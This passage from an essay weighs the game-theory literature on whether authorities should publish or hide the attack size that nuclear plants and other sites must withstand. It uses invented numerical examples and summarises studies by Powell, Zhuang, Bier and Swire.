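An authority can also publish a label that is vaguer than a number. Suppose that 75 of 100 sites can stop 4 people and the other 25 can stop 9, and that attackers know these totals but not which site is which. A team of 5 would win at three sites out of four and expect to gain 1, so secrecy does not deter it. Full publication deters attacks on only the 25 strong sites. If the authority instead labels the 25 strong sites and 40 of the weak ones "protected", a team of 5 would expect to lose slightly by attacking a labelled site, so the label deters attacks on all 65.

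This works even if attackers know exactly how the authority awards the label, provided that they cannot find out which labelled sites are weak. Zhuang and colleagues found the same thing in an example where some defenders falsely claim to have paid for patrols. The attacker stays away because nine in ten claims are true, so an attack is not worthwhile.

Models published since 2021 include this kind of partial disclosure. In one, the defender's budget is large or small by chance, and the defender commits beforehand to a rule for sending an imprecise signal of its size. The attacker infers what he can from the signal and then decides how much to spend.

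*Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2019) studies blurred signals about the defender's ability to retaliate after a cyber attack she may be unable to trace. Some of these signals help her by deterring the attacker and others, more surprisingly, by making him attack more. The number of attacks is therefore a poor measure of whether a disclosure policy works. Bier made a similar point about physical targets, where occasional small attacks may mean that the defences have diverted terrorists from worse ones.

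Blurred labels reduce accountability, though. The people living near the 40 weak sites would see a label that was true on average but false for their site. They could not object, and neither could a critic who wanted to know whether 4 was enough. The authority would also have to choose which weak sites to favour, presumably in secret.

### Which model fits a threshold

Most of this literature is about where to put defences, whereas a threat specification usually sets one level for many sites. If every American plant must stop an attacking team of the same size, publishing that size would show an attacker how large a team he needs and whether some other kind of target would be easier, but not which plant to choose.

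Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examined a defender who knows which of her sites are vulnerable and an attacker who does not. Spending more on a weak site reduces the damage from an attack there, but it may also show the attacker that the site is weak. Powell found an equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its choices alone) in which the defender ignores differences in vulnerability when she divides her money, so the attacker learns nothing from her spending.

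This is a strong argument for hiding which plants failed their mock attacks, and for not letting a burst of building work reveal it. It is a much weaker argument for hiding a number that applies equally to all plants.

Single-target models come closer to the threshold problem, but they often leave out the attacker's choice of strength. Zhuang and Bier (2007) pointed out that most earlier work let attackers choose only between options such as attacking and not attacking, although a defender needs to predict how much effort an attacker will put in. Their own model covers terrorism and natural disasters and has no private information. In it, the defender does at least as well by telling the truth as by keeping quiet.

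*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender who may tell the truth, lie or say nothing. According to a summary of the results by Zhuang and colleagues, truthful disclosure is best when the attacker already knows everything else about the defender, but secrecy or deception may be better when the defender knows something the attacker does not. An authority with a secret threshold has such private information, so the second result is the relevant one. It shows that secrecy can be better, but not that it usually is.

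A model of a threat specification would have one defence level for all sites, an attacker who chooses how many people to send, and sites whose real strength varies around the specified level. The invented example has only the first two. It also assumes a single attacker with no other target. If he could attack something else for the same gain, publishing a 9 would displace the attack rather than prevent it.

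Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only the owners of buildings of more than 100 storeys can afford it. Terrorists who moved on to 99-storey buildings would do almost as much damage. The owners of the tallest buildings would gain from the technology, and from advertising it, but the country would gain very little.

Some attackers also prefer a difficult target. Bier mentions computer hackers who take pride in breaking into well-defended systems, and terrorists who may get more publicity from hitting the Pentagon than from hitting an undefended target. If each extra unit of protection in the example added 1 to the value of success, the attacker would gain 7 at every published threshold, so none would deter him.

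### When protection declines gradually

The sharp threshold exaggerates the value of knowing the exact number, because one extra attacker turns certain defeat into certain victory. The NRC instead expects a guard force's strength to decline gradually. Suppose that a team equal to the threshold has an even chance of winning, and that each person added or removed changes that chance by 20 percentage points, up to certainty or down to zero. With a threshold of 4, the attacker's chances change with team size as follows.

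| Team size | Sharp threshold: chance of success | Expected gain | Gradual decline: chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | −3 | 30% | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0% | −4 | 50% | 0 |
| 5 | 100% | 3 | 70% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 2 | 90% | 1.2 |
| 7 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

If protection declines gradually, an attacker who knows the threshold does best with 6 people, 1.5 times the threshold, and gains less than half of what he would if it were sharp. More importantly, a wrong guess hurts him much less. If he thinks the threshold is 3 and it is sharp, he sends 4 people and loses 4 instead of gaining 3. If protection declines gradually, he sends 5 and his expected gain is 0.6 instead of 1.2. Secrecy therefore reduces his payoff by 7 in the first case and by 0.6 in the second.

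A rough idea of the site's strength is still useful to an attacker. Every team expects to lose against a threshold of 9, and an attacker who thinks any number from 1 to 10 is equally likely still does best not to attack. The exact number determines whether he should attack only near the point where attacking stops being worthwhile, which is between 5 and 6 here, and he has little to gain there.

If protection declines gradually as the number of attackers rises, an authority reveals little more by publishing "about 4" than "around 3 to 5". The remaining question is whether to reveal the general strength of the defence. A bomb barrier may fail much more abruptly than a guard force as the threat grows, so the same authority could reasonably publish a range for the number of attackers but keep the size of the bomb secret.

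### What attackers learn from each other

The game theorists mostly ask whether disclosure changes the attacker's decision. The legal scholar Peter Swire also asked what defenders learn from it. His *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
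| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is clearly right in the open source case and clearly wrong in the military one. Swire's "information sharing" cases are harder, because telling everybody helps both sides and telling only the defenders may be impossible. He thinks disclosure helps defenders more when many third parties use the system, nobody can reach them without attackers listening, and no chain of command can order them to improve their defences. These conditions fit police departments buying vests much better than they fit an army or a few dozen licensed reactor sites.

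Thresholds are hard to place in this table because whether to publish one depends on the number. In the example, publishing a 4 helps the attacker a great deal, while publishing a 9 only deters him. An authority that decides case by case will naturally publish the numbers that deter and hide the ones that help attackers, so attackers can again infer from silence that a hidden number would help them. The authority would do better to place all thresholds in the table as a class, before it knows the numbers.

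Swire's other main variable is whether the attack is the first of its kind. His 2001 draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but if he survives, or his friends see him fall, everyone else will walk round it. Secrecy therefore works best when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt, and they cannot tell each other what they learned.

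Attacks reveal a secret threshold in the same way. When the five people attacked the site with the secret threshold of 9, they expected it to be 4 or less. Other attackers learn from their failure that it is at least 5, so the site gains a reputation for strength. If those attackers now think that every number from 5 to 10 is equally likely, an attack will not be worthwhile for a team of any size. If the five people had attacked a site with a secret threshold of 4 and won, the others would have learned that five is enough.

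A nuclear plant may go decades without an armed attack, so its threshold, the strength of attacker it must withstand, could stay secret. A checkpoint that attackers can test for the price of a ticket gives them far more chances to learn its threshold. Swire distinguishes defences that become apparent when they work from defences such as hidden cameras, which an attacker may pass without noticing. An authority could therefore publish its threshold and still have good reason to hide its cameras.

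Swire warns in the draft that government agencies, which face no competitors, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. If so, an agency's preference for secrecy is weak evidence that secrecy is the better policy. His argument is about incentives in general and does not show that any particular agency has kept too much secret.

Some evidence on how disclosure affects real attackers comes from software flaws. The 2015 study *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that after full public disclosure of a flaw, attacks started sooner and spread to more of the possible targets, while the total number of attacks stayed the same. The effect was stronger when many flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers struck when security staff were busy. This fits Swire's view that disclosure can help attackers in the short run. But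 disclosing a software flaw reveals a method of attack, so the finding is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing a threshold.

### Attackers who miscalculate

The models described so far assume that attackers calculate well. Zhuang and colleagues cite an exception, Crawford's 2003 model of players with limited rationality, in which a defender can keep sending deceptive signals even though they cost nothing to send.

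If real attackers miscalculate, secrecy in the invented example is less reliable than the arithmetic would make it. It deters only an attacker who takes the high thresholds seriously, and someone who wants to attack can persuade himself that the true number is 3. A published 9 leaves him less room for wishful thinking, as long as he believes it. But an overconfident attacker may also think his five people can do the work of ten, and then neither policy would stop him.

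An attacker who is willing to die may also weigh losses differently. If he did not care about losing people, he would send 11 to a site with a secret threshold and be certain to win, and from a published threshold of 9 he would learn only that 10 were enough. Neither policy would deter him unless he could not find enough people.
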